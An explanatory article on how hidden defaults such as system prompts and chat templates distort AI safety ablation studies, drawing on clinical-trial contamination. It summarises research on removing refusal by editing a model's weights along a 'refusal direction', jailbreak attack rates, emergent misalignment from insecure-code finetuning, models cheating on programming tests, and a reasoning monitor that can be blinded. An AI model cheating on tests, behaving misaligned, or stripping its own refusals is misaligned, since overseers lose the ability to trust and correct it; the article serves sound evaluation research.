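# Configuration contamination in AI safety ablation studies

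## What a contaminated baseline is and how it distorts a result

In an ablation study, researchers remove or disable one component of a system, hold the rest fixed, and measure what changes. Machine learning researchers rely on these studies because a new system usually combines several parts, and its overall score doesn't show which of them mattered. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, lists the usual designs: remove one component from the full system, start from a simple system and add components one by one, or replace a component with a simpler alternative. In AI safety, the component is typically a protective measure, such as a filter on harmful requests, and the outcome is how often the system does something harmful.

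An ablation comparison works only if the two versions differ in the way the researchers believe they do. AI software takes its settings from many places, including some settings that no one chose. If one of these leaves a safety measure running in the version that should lack it, the researchers compare two protected systems, and the measure looks weaker than it is. Configuration contamination is an unintended setting that makes a version in the comparison differ from its description. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats safety evaluations as laboratory experiments and asks what each one measured and what claims the measurement supports. Contamination makes the measurement itself wrong, so wording the claims carefully cannot fix the study.

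### A guardrail, on and off

Suppose a developer adds a guardrail to a chatbot. The guardrail is a separate classifier or filter that can block a request or reply. To measure how much it helps, the developer sends a set of harmful requests through the system twice, once with the guardrail (the treatment arm) and once without it (the control arm). The control arm's result is the baseline. A judge, often another language model, marks each reply as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a reply judged harmful, so a lower rate is safer. If the rate is 60% in the control arm and 20% in the treatment arm, the guardrail's effect is −40 percentage points.

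The harness, system prompt and chat template also sit between the request and the score, and any of them can add a safety measure to an arm that should not have it. A harness feeds tasks to the model, gives it tools, and records or scores the results. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the user's message, and software often adds one without the user seeing it. A chat template is the code that turns a list of messages into the exact text the model reads, and it can insert its own default system prompt.

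Even a clean ablation has a narrow meaning. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), a study of database agents, points out that removing a tool shows how much one configuration depends on it. That is the right thing to know before removing the tool without replacing it, but it does not show whether a cheaper substitute would do as well. A difference near zero can also be the sum of two large effects of opposite sign. So "the guardrail contributes 40 points" means that this system, set up this way, does 40 points worse without it.

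### Where a run's settings come from

A program typically starts with default values in its code. It then reads a configuration file, which may replace some of them. It may also read environment variables, which are named values it inherits from the session that starts it. Finally, it reads any flags that the user types on the command line. The resolved configuration is the set of values in force when the run executes, after the program has combined all of these sources. Commonly, flags override environment variables, which override files, which override defaults, but each program's developers choose their own order.

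Here is how the control arm of the guardrail experiment could go wrong under that arrangement:

| Layer | Guardrail setting | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Default in the code | on | the harness developers |
| Configuration file | off | the researcher, for the control arm |
| Environment variable | on | an old start-up script on a shared server |
| Command-line flag | none | nobody typed one |
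| Resolved configuration | on | the environment variable overrode the file |

The researcher opens the file, sees "off", and writes in the paper that the control arm had no guardrail. Nothing crashes, and the harness produces a plausible score.

*Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (2026) describes one sensible defence. Its system keeps all runtime settings in a single typed configuration object, so researchers can switch off each major subsystem from one file and compare configurations rather than separate branches of code. This helps only with settings in that object, not with those defined elsewhere, such as a default safety system prompt like the one Meta shipped with its Llama 2 models.

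Experimenters also cannot turn off some protections. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes an ablation design for a business agent with several safety layers, most of which a flag can disable. The layer that limits which data the agent can touch is built into the storage software, so it stays on in every arm. The paper states this openly. The full flag-by-flag study, which the paper leaves to future work, would therefore measure what each of the other layers adds on top of this limit. The flag names also make it easy to mislabel the arms. Enabling `bypassPermissionFiltering` or `skipValidation` disables the protection, so anyone who reads "enabled" as "protected" will label the arms the wrong way round.

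### Three faults

In a treated control arm, the case in the table above, the safety measure is present in runs that should lack it. This makes the baseline look safer than it would without the measure, so the measure appears less effective than it is.

The treatment arm can also be misconfigured, for example when the guardrail fails to load, times out and lets requests through, or runs with a different threshold from the one in the paper. If the guardrail is missing, the treatment arm behaves like the baseline, so the two arms show little difference, as they do when the guardrail is left on in the control arm. If it is altered, the experiment measures a different guardrail, whose effect could be larger or smaller than that of the intended one. Researchers can detect a missing guardrail, or one left on in the control arm, with a manipulation check, which measures whether the treatment was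 present in one arm and absent in the other.

A shared setting is harder to spot, because both arms have it and the guardrail really is on in one and off in the other. The setting changes how much the guardrail can do. *DAGLoop* (2026), a paper on automated AI research, gives notation that makes the point precisely. Let $f(C)$ be the score of a system that contains the set of components $C$. Adding component $i$ changes the score by

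$$\delta_{i|C} = f(C \cup \{i\}) - f(C).$$

The difference is conditional on $C$. If $i$ is the guardrail and $C$ contains a strong, hidden safety prompt that the researchers did not describe, they have measured $\delta_{i|C}$ correctly but are wrong to report it as the guardrail's effect on a plain model. A manipulation check on the guardrail would still pass, so it would not reveal the error.

### The arithmetic of dilution

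A treated control arm and an untreated treatment arm obey the same formula. Let $b$ be the average attack success rate without the guardrail, and let the guardrail change it by $D$, the same amount for every run. A share $p_T$ of the treatment runs and a share $p_C$ of the control runs really have the guardrail. The control arm is then a mixture of unprotected and protected runs, with average

$$(1 - p_C)\,b + p_C\,(b + D) = b + p_C D.$$

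By the same reasoning the treatment arm averages $b + p_T D$. Subtracting one from the other removes $b$ and leaves

$$\text{observed difference} = (p_T - p_C)\,D.$$

Suppose $D = -40$ points and the guardrail is active in all treatment runs, so $p_T = 1$, but also in half of the control runs, so $p_C = 0.5$. The observed difference is $(1 - 0.5) \times (-40) = -20$ points. In the running example, half the control runs are at 60% and half at 20%, so the measured baseline is 40% instead of 60%. The treatment arm is still at 20%, so the guardrail appears half as effective as it is.

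Extreme values are likely in software because a default usually applies to every run. $p_C$ is therefore often 1, and the observed difference is then zero, apart from noise, whatever $D$ is. This is dangerous for safety work because a team that sees no difference may conclude that the guardrail does nothing and remove it. If a misread `skipValidation` flag swaps the arms, then $p_T = 0$ and $p_C = 1$, and a guardrail that prevents 40 points of harm appears to cause 40 points of harm. Intermediate values occur when the fault affects only some machines or tasks, for instance when only one of two servers has the stray environment variable.

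If the shares are known and differ, a researcher can undo the dilution by dividing the observed difference by $p_T - p_C$. *Instrumental variables methods reconcile intention-to-screen effects across pragmatic cancer screening trials* (Angrist and Hull, 2023) derives this correction for medical trials in which people decline the treatment on offer. In NordICC, a trial of colonoscopy in Poland, Norway and Sweden, only 42% of those invited had the procedure, and an invitation cut the incidence of bowel cancer by 0.19 percentage points. In a British trial of sigmoidoscopy, 71% took part and the reduction was 0.37 points, about twice as large, which is surprising for a less invasive examination. After the correction, the estimates are 0.44 and 0.52 points, close enough that differences in uptake explain most of the gap.

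Angrist and Hull also show that when $D$ is not the same for everyone, the corrected figure is the average effect among people whose treatment the trial changed. In the guardrail example, if the server with the stray variable handled all the long requests, then long requests had the guardrail in both arms, and the experiment measured the guardrail's effect on short requests only.

The correction also assumes that assignment to an arm affects the outcome only through the treatment. An ablation violates this assumption when the flag that disables the guardrail also shortens the system prompt. Researchers usually guard against this with a sham arm, which receives everything that accompanies the treatment except its active part. The division also magnifies error, so doubling an estimate from −20 to −40 doubles its margin of error. Detecting a half-sized effect directly takes roughly four times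 as many runs as detecting the full effect.

### The clinical origin of the word

This sense of "contamination" comes from clinical trials. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the receipt of active treatment by participants in the control arm. The review covered 234 mental health trials whose reports discussed contamination, only 27 of which tried to measure how much had occurred. Among the 23 that counted treated controls, the median share treated was 13%. By the dilution formula, contamination at that level reduces the measured effect by 13% if the treatment arm is intact, which is tolerable. In a quarter of the 23, however, at least a third of the controls were treated.

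The best-known example is the prostate part of the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) trial in the United States, reported in *Mortality Results from a Randomized Prostate-Cancer Screening Trial* (Andriole, Crawford and colleagues, 2009). The trial assigned 38,343 men to annual screening with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) and 38,350 men to usual care, which in America already included many PSA tests. In the screening arm, 85% of men complied with the test. In the control arm, 40% had it in the first year and 52% in the sixth, though the original design had allowed for only 20%, so $p_T - p_C$ started at 0.45 and fell to 0.33. After seven years, 50 men in the screening arm and 44 in the control arm had died of prostate cancer, a rate ratio of 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.70).

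The measured level of contamination depends on how much testing counts as treatment. Andriole and colleagues counted a man as contaminated only if he had had the test within the past year as part of a routine examination. Shoag, Nyame and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering the Trade-offs of Prostate Cancer Screening*, estimated that nearly 90% of controls had undergone PSA testing, and concluded that the trial could not be used to compare screening with no screening. Tsodikov, Gulati and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling the effects of screening on prostate cancer mortality*, likewise held that the trial compared an organised screening programme with opportunistic screening. But they still used its records, pooling them with those of a European trial that had far less testing among its controls and had found a 21% reduction in deaths. Their model replaced the label "screened" or "unscreened"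 with an estimate of how intensively each arm was tested. They estimated that screening as performed in the American trial lowered the risk of death by 27–32% relative to no screening.

Andriole and colleagues argued that testing among the controls was not enough to eliminate the expected effects of screening, since the screening arm still had 22% more diagnoses. They suspected that better treatment had reduced any benefit in both arms. The 27–32% estimate also comes from a model that relies on the European data. Dividing the American result by 0.4 could not produce it, because the American rate ratio was above 1 and would stay above 1 however much the effect was scaled up. But the trial's confidence interval was wide enough to include a 25% reduction in deaths, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit diluted by more than half. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force relied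 heavily on these two trials when it recommended against routine PSA testing.

Some of the treatment group can miss the treatment while some of the controls receive it. *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer* reports that in CAP, a British trial of the same test, 60% of the men assigned to screening did not receive it and 10–15% of the controls did. The difference between the shares screened, $p_T - p_C$, was therefore between 0.25 and 0.30, so the trial could show at most about a third of the effect of screening.

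Machine learning researchers also use "contamination" for a different fault, in which test questions leak into a model's training data. That leak affects the model's weights and inflates its score because the model has seen the answers. If both arms of an ablation use the same model, the leak raises both scores and may leave the difference between them roughly intact. Configuration contamination can make the difference wrong even when each score is accurate for the system that produced it.

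### When two safety measures overlap

The dilution formula does not cover a shared setting, where $p_T = 1$ and $p_C = 0$ and the trouble lies in $D$. For guardrails the commonest reason is that the model refuses many harmful requests by itself. Suppose the model refuses a share $r$ of them, and every request that it does not refuse draws a harmful reply. The baseline attack success rate is $1 - r$. Now add a guardrail that catches a share $g$ of the requests, independently of whether the model would have refused them. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both, so the rate becomes $(1 - r)(1 - g)$, and the guardrail's measured benefit is

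$$(1 - r) - (1 - r)(1 - g) = g(1 - r).$$

With $g = 0.5$ throughout:

| Model refuses ($r$) | Attack success, guardrail off | Attack success, guardrail on | Measured benefit | Possible range without independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 30 to 50 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 0 to 50 points |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 0 to 10 points |

The guardrail is the same in every row, but a forgotten safety prompt that raises $r$ from 0.2 to 0.9 in both arms cuts the guardrail's measured benefit from 40 points to 5. Conversely, a leftover instruction to comply with everything lowers $r$ and makes the guardrail look better than it would in use. Reporting the proportional reduction helps somewhat, since it is one half in all three rows. However, with 100 test requests, the last row compares 10 successes with 5, and chance alone can produce a gap of that size.

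Real systems show the same pattern. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested a text guardrail that blocked all 100 of their harmful requests. The model behind it, a version of Qwen3-VL, refused most of those requests on its own. Attack success was only 3% without a guardrail, so the guardrail could reduce it by at most 3 points. They also presented the same requests as pictures of text to a guardrail that can read images, and it blocked 99 of 100. This guardrail reduced attack success from 6% to 0 on Qwen3-VL and from 60% to 2% on Pixtral-12B, which answers such requests far more readily. The formula predicts reductions of about 6 and 59 points, close to the measured 6 and 58.

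That close fit is weak evidence for independence, because when a guardrail catches nearly everything, the benefit is almost the same whether or not the assumption holds. At $g = 0.5$ the assumption matters a great deal. Guardrails and models tend to recognise the same blatant requests and miss the same disguised ones. Where that happens, the model would have refused many of the requests the guardrail catches, so the benefit falls below $g(1 - r)$. If the overlap is as large as possible, the benefit is $g - r$, or zero if $r$ is larger. A guardrail trained on the model's known failures would do better than the formula predicts, up to $g$ or $1 - r$, whichever is smaller. The last column of the table gives these limits.

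A researcher who has the control arm's replies can avoid the assumption by running the guardrail on only the requests that the model answered harmfully. The share the guardrail catches, multiplied by $1 - r$, is its benefit for that model and configuration, however much the two measures overlap.

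## A safety system prompt supplied by default: Llama 2 and Qwen

When Meta released its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, its software added a two-paragraph system prompt to any conversation that did not already have one. The prompt instructs the model to be "helpful, respectful and honest", to answer "as helpfully as possible, while being safe", and to avoid harmful, unethical, toxic or illegal content. It also instructs the model to keep its replies socially unbiased and to explain why a question makes no sense instead of answering it. A researcher who used this software and entered only a harmful request was therefore testing the model together with the safety prompt.

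After users complained that the models refused harmless questions, Meta stopped including the system prompt by default in its code and kept the text only as an example for people who wanted to experiment with it. It still advised developers to keep running safety classifiers. After that change, "Llama 2 7B Chat, default settings" could refer to the same weights with a safety prompt, in an old copy of Meta's code, or without one, in a new copy.

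Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains widely used software for running them, made the default system prompt optional. When njbrake reported a bug in *Issue with LlaMA-2 Chat Template (and out of date documentation)*, a Hugging Face developer posted a revised chat template that shows how the option works. The template first checks for a system message from the user. If there is none, it inserts the default message only when a flag named `USE_DEFAULT_PROMPT` is true.

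The HarmBench benchmark, a collection of harmful requests with a classifier that scores the replies, specifies that testers should use each model's default system prompt. Two papers could therefore both name Llama 2 7B Chat and follow reasonable conventions, yet test different systems. If one paper tested a guardrail with the prompt and the other tested a different guardrail without it, the second guardrail would probably look better for that reason alone.

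### Removing refusal, with the prompt and without it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, measured how much the prompt matters once something else has gone from the model. Their experiment is an ablation in the literal sense. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They repeated this for every layer of the model and several positions in the text, then used 32 further instructions of each kind to pick the single most effective "refusal direction". Finally they edited the weights. Every matrix $W$ that writes to the model's running internal state lost its component along that direction:

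$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length one. The edited model can no longer represent the direction, and it mostly stops refusing.

They then sent 159 HarmBench requests to the edited models, once with the default system prompt and once without it. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Unedited, default prompt | Edited, default prompt | Edited, no prompt |
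|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Removing the default system prompt raises the number of successful attacks on Llama 2 7B from 36 to 127. Someone who saw only the default-prompt figures would conclude that the direction accounts for little of Llama 2's refusal, and that larger Llama 2 models resist the edit much better, since success falls fivefold from 7B to 70B. Without the prompt, it falls by only about a fifth, and the 13B and 70B models are level. All three Llama 2 models become much easier to attack without the prompt, but successful attacks drop by 15 on Alibaba's Qwen 14B and by seven on Qwen 7B, which is too few to mean much.

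The difference between the first and last columns combines the effect of the edit with the effect of removing the prompt, because the unedited models in the first column had the prompt. An unedited Llama 2 7B might also answer some of the 127 requests without the prompt. There may be few such requests, since the unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests on another benchmark, JailbreakBench, and the chat templates that Arditi and colleagues print for their models contain no system prompt. But that test used different requests and a different scoring method.

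Even the default-prompt baseline is not a perfect match. With one reply per request, 159 replies could not produce rates of 0.5%, 7.0%, 8.5% or 9.5%, but 200 replies could. The unedited figures therefore probably come from a run over a larger set of requests. This hardly matters for Llama 2, since the rates are so close to zero.

Comparisons with other attacks can be similarly misleading. GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to each request, succeeded on 34.5% of requests to Llama 2 7B with the default prompt. The weight edit succeeded on 79.9% without the prompt, and there is no such figure for GCG. Comparing these two numbers would credit the edit with the effect of omitting the prompt.

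Arditi and colleagues reported both figures because the right one depends on the attacker's access. They argued that HarmBench's rule is sensible for a system that outsiders can reach only through its interface. But their own attack requires the weights, and anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt.

Llama 2's safety prompt protects an edited Llama 2 but does very little for an edited Qwen. Qwen's default prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant," and Arditi and colleagues expected this difference in wording to explain the gap between the two families. When they gave Llama 2's safety prompt to the edited Qwen models, attack success went from 79.2% to 75.5% for Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% for Qwen 14B. They also tried twelve system-prompt settings on each 7B model. Attack success averaged 30.0% for Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen,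 with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. They suggested that Llama 2 may respond more to system-level instructions, and left a systematic study to others.

That follow-up did not test Llama 2 with a neutral prompt like Qwen's, which would have served as a sham arm. Of the twelve settings, two contained no text and ten asked for safe or ethical conduct. Without a sham arm, we cannot tell whether Llama 2 was reacting to the safety instructions or to the presence of any system prompt. The results do show that a prompt's effect cannot be estimated by reading it or by using an estimate from another model.

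### Text that a template adds

Llama 2's default system prompt looks like a safety measure, but some other defaults look like routine setup. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) reports that the default system prompt of the Qwen 2.5 models states the model's name and maker. The template inserts this text whenever the first message is not a system message. A Llama 3.2 template adds lines even to a system message that the user has written, as rstaruch found by printing the rendered text (*Apply chat template function strange behaviour*).

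| Template | System message supplied | System text the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | none | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." |
| Qwen 2.5 | the researcher's own | the researcher's own |
| Llama 3.2 | none | "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 26 Jul 2024" |
| Llama 3.2 | the researcher's own | the same two lines, then the researcher's own |

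In each case the template also puts markers around the system text, and then a marker that opens the user's turn.

Suppose a team wants to measure the effect of its safety prompt on a Qwen 2.5 model, and deletes the prompt to make a control arm. The control arm then runs with Qwen's default system prompt, so the team measures the difference between two system prompts, not the effect of adding a safety prompt to a model that has none. That difference may still be useful, since many users will run the model with the default prompt.

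The Llama date lines can also change between runs. A member of the Meta Llama organisation on Hugging Face told rstaruch that the lines were intentional, and that the newer template uses the current date unless the user overrides it. Another user replied that the date was always 26 July 2024, although it was November by then. Both can be right, because the template falls back on that fixed date when the surrounding software does not supply the current one. If the software does supply it, a treatment arm run on Monday and a control arm run on Tuesday receive slightly different text; otherwise, every run has the same wrong date. Users can set the date through an option, but they have to edit the template or its output to remove the lines.

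The template can also change while the weights stay the same. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin compared two versions of the Llama 3.1 template and found that an update had added the date lines. The lines matched an example prompt in Meta's documentation, but another user complained that the implicit prefix was causing "massive headaches". A team that ran its baseline before the update and downloaded the files again for the treatment arm would have picked up the change without changing its own code. The effect on safety scores may well be tiny. One user asked whether the lines affect performance, but nobody in the discussion had measured it.

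Qwen's *核心概念* ("Core Concepts"), part of the developers' documentation, states that Qwen models have no default system message from Qwen 3 onwards. Hugging Face notes that Qwen 3 can still name its maker without one. This change makes a control arm easier to build, but a script written for Qwen 2.5 and rerun on Qwen 3 loses a system prompt that its author may never have known about. The templates can still set other defaults. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a page offering replacement templates, reports that the official one for Qwen 3.8 sets reasoning effort to "xhigh" unless the user changes it.

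### Inoculation prompting

System prompts also appear in training data, and the effect of changing the prompt between training and testing can be mistaken for a safety effect. The main dispute is about a remedy for emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

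Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed adding a short system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait to the training examples, and removing it at test time. In their simplest demonstration, every training reply was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English. They also reported less emergent misalignment. A second study, from Anthropic's fellows programme, used the same idea against models that cheat on programming tests.

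The treated model is trained with one prompt and tested with another, while the untreated model may have the same prompt in both. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the inoculation prompt's meaning from the effect of changing the prompt. Finetuned models often tie what they learn to whatever fixed text accompanied the training data. If that is all that happens, an irrelevant sentence should work as well as an inoculation prompt, and it should also suppress the traits the developer wanted to keep.

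Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this in seven setups from the two studies. They trained some models with an irrelevant system prompt, such as a fact about the planet Venus, as a sham arm. They trained others with thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, which keep its meaning but remove the fixed text. They also varied the neutral prompt the models saw in training and in testing.

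Two of the setups had an extra version, which makes nine comparisons. Irrelevant prompts suppressed at least some traits in seven of them, strongly in two and moderately in five. One comparison was inconclusive, and in the Spanish-and-capitals setup the irrelevant prompts made the traits generalise better. The inoculation prompts reduced the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one in six of the nine. Rewording them usually brought back some of the wanted trait, but often brought back the unwanted one too.

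In the result closest to the template problem, which involves no inoculation, Riché and Warncke finetuned a model on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt and tested it under "You are a helpful assistant". They saw significantly less emergent misalignment than when they used the same prompt for both. The same happened with training data that teaches models to exploit flawed scoring rules. Neither prompt mentions safety. A researcher who leaves the system message empty in training, so that the template fills it in, and then tests with a standard assistant prompt gives the control arm part of the treatment's effect, which makes inoculation look weaker than it is. Matching the prompts only in the control arm makes inoculation look stronger than it is, because the whole effect of the mismatch is then counted as inoculation.

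Prompting can reverse the sign of a result. One experiment measures how persuasive a model becomes after finetuning on arguments from an online debating forum. The earlier study gave the starting model, Qwen2-7B, a persuasion score of about 0.08. Riché and Warncke got about 0.32 and attributed the gap to subtle differences in prompting. The training data scored 0.17 to 0.18, so training raised persuasion from the first baseline but lowered it from the second.

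Riché and Warncke's evidence is limited because each plotted point comes from a single training run and the models are small. The grades "strong" and "moderate" also do not measure what share of the original effect the mismatch explains, which Riché and Warncke said they could not determine. They wrote that past results are "not invalid", and that inoculation, where it works well, works mainly by inoculating.

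They also worried that a very specific prompt leaves the model almost nothing to learn, because a model asked for exactly what the training data contains already behaves that way. Mallen, a co-author of the fellows' study, has said that specific prompts gave its best results, and quotes one instructing the model to write code that passes only the test provided. Some of that success could be because the model learned little in training.

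The original authors have not issued a rebuttal, which is unsurprising because they include Riché and Warncke. Tan, the lead author, has since co-written *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which adds evidence on the same side. The paper took models that pass the usual tests and compared their behaviour with and without various prompts. The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version finetuned on secure code did so under those prompts, so the prompts alone did not cause the misalignment.

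They found the same pattern after other treatments. In the table, a cue is wording that resembles the training data or repeats the inoculation prompt. The figures show the share of answers that were misaligned.

| Training | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
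| Insecure code, requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Facts matching Hitler's biography, inoculated | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

In the last experiment, models without inoculation called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies when asked their name. With inoculation and no system prompt, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of replies. Putting the inoculation prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%, and a prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of replies. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

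Training a model on its own outputs reduced misalignment in some cases. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong trivia answers, about 12% of its answers under the exact inoculation prompt were misaligned if it had trained on its own replies, compared with about 22% if it had trained on another model's. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt had no effect on the model trained on its own replies.

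The best evidence that the prompt's meaning matters comes from *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, which compared inoculation prompts with placebo prompts in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. The paper reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%, and that prompts asking for the bad trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did. Some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which would not happen if the prompt were a simple on-off switch. So inoculation has an effect beyond the change of prompt, at least in these models.

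How the prompts are distributed over the training data also matters. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares three versions of the same training data, with identical requests and replies. In one, every example has the inoculation prompt. In the other two, 5% of the examples instead have either a single neutral prompt or varied prompts that do not request the trait. On average over six setups, the varied prompts were the most effective at keeping the unwanted trait from appearing when it was not requested. But in a setup that taught poetic style, the single neutral prompt led to more of this leakage than inoculating every example did. A stray default prompt on 5% of training examples can therefore move the result in either direction.

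### Does the default prompt belong in the test?

One could object that this treats a safety feature as a flaw. Meta wrote the Llama 2 prompt to make the model safer, and people who used the model as supplied got that protection. On this view, a test that removes the prompt measures a product nobody shipped, and the low attack success rates in the default-prompt column are the correct ones.

The objection to removing the system prompt is right for a hosted service whose users cannot change it. Testing without the prompt would count harms that outsiders cannot cause, and if a guardrail adds only two points on top of a strong prompt, that is its full benefit to the company running the service. But anyone who downloads open weights such as Llama 2 can delete the prompt, and Meta itself stopped supplying it by default. A result that holds only with the prompt in place is therefore weak evidence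 of what a determined attacker can do with the weights.

The objection also assumes that there is a single default. Meta withdrew its Llama 2 prompt, an update added date lines to Llama 3.1, and Qwen dropped its default between one generation and the next. If a paper reports "default settings" without giving a version or the rendered text, readers have to guess which product it tested. Many companies also write their own system prompts for the models they deploy, so the default is one prompt among thousands. The findings of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a clean score under the default can hide a good deal of bad behavior under other prompts.

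Even when a system prompt belongs in a test, the description of the test should include it. A team that wants to serve both kinds of reader can run all four combinations of prompt and component. This doubles the number of runs, which adds a lot of work if each run means training a model, but little if it means collecting replies. Arditi and colleagues published results for three of the four combinations for Llama 2. The fourth would have required 159 more replies from each of three models.

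## A default flag and an unexpanded variable: two runs that looked normal

In August 2026, two research groups published accounts of configuration errors in their own experiments. One was training models to reason in Greek and the other was comparing ways for an AI agent to use online tools, so neither was testing a safety measure. Both faulty runs finished normally and produced a believable number, as a run with a forgotten guardrail would.

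### Reasoning switched off by default

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek when the question is in Greek. The models can either write out their working, called a trace, before answering (reasoning mode) or answer straight away (direct mode). In both modes, the prompt specifies a final line in a set form, such as "The answer is" followed by a letter. The fallback rate is the share of answers that lack this line.

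In reasoning mode, the fine-tuned Qwen model left out the line in 24% of its answers to 5,156 Greek questions. The researchers then trained it further with reinforcement learning, partly to fix this. For a "before" figure, they had the stored 24%, but they also generated fresh answers with the model from before that training, and these left out the line 1.1% of the time.

Chance could not explain the gap. The model was the same and always chose the most probable next token, so a rerun should have given nearly the same answers. Either the answers or the scoring had changed. An audit had already shown that the scorer misread numbers in Greek notation, where 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the current scorer on the stored answers.

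| Answers | Scorer | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|
| stored | original | 24% |
| stored | current | 24.1% |
| new | current | 1.1% |

The first two rows agree, which clears the scorer. The last two use the same scorer, so the answers themselves must differ.

The cause was a default in the software that generated the answers. The chat template disabled reasoning for every prompt unless the user passed a flag. Four GPUs had run for four hours, producing direct-mode answers and saving them under a filename that labelled them as reasoning mode. Kirouane and Petrocheilos discarded the mislabelled files and added the flag to their test's definition.

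Reinforcement learning brought the fallback rate down to 2.5%, a large improvement on 24% that would have looked like slight damage next to 1.1%. Without the stored figure, 1.1% would have raised no suspicion, because the original Qwen model left out the line in about 1.2% of its answers before any Greek training, going by the rates that Kirouane and Petrocheilos give for each subject. The natural conclusion would have been that the Greek training had not harmed the model's answer format.

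They were also lucky in which model they were testing. An early version of their fine-tuned model based on OpenAI's Gpt-OSS had a fallback rate of 70% in reasoning mode and 67% in direct mode. The same mistake on that model would have moved the rate by about three points, a change few people would have investigated.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that only a same-day rerun of a known quantity will catch such a default. That seems too pessimistic. They already had the share of reasoning-mode answers with an empty trace, which would have served as a manipulation check. With reasoning disabled, nearly every trace should have been empty, so this measure would have exposed the fault without an earlier result for comparison.

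The same default could spoil a safety study. Suppose a team tests a monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace for signs of a harmful plan. If the template disables reasoning, the monitor has nothing to read and raises no alarms, and the team may conclude that the monitor doesn't work. If reasoning is off in only one arm, the comparison also mixes the effect of the monitor with the effect of reasoning on the model's behaviour.

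### A credential that the software never filled in

In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for an agent to work with GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In one arm, the agent used GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to publish a list of operations that agents can call. In the other, it typed ordinary commands. Every run had the same six-step job, including creating a branch, applying a patch and opening a pull request (a proposal to merge the change). The researchers used seven agent programs and five models. After each run, they checked the repository instead of trusting the agent's report.

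They also kept the arms separate. In the MCP arm, the server had its own credential and the agent's command line had none, so an agent that tried to switch to ordinary GitHub commands would visibly fail.

In the configuration file for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, the researchers wrote the server's credential as a variable name. Claude Code was supposed to replace the name with the secret value, but it does this only for names in brackets (`${VAR}` in Anthropic's documentation). The researchers had left out the brackets, so the server started with the variable's name as its password, and GitHub refused every call.

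Even a correctly bracketed name can fail to expand. In *Config interpolation ${env:NAME} not working in headers for remote MCP servers*, a user reported that Cursor, another coding tool, filled in such variables for local servers but sent the literal text to remote ones.

The failed Claude Code run looked normal from outside. The agent received the server's full list of 44 tools, called some of them, and completed part of the job at an ordinary-looking cost. The record contained no error, so anyone reading the results would have thought that MCP was not enough for the job. The only clue was the agent's closing message, which named the unexpanded variable.

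The researchers corrected the credential, confirmed with GitHub that it worked, and repeated the run three times. The agent completed the job every time, using MCP tools throughout. The repeat that used the most tokens used only 1.19 times as many as the one that used the fewest.

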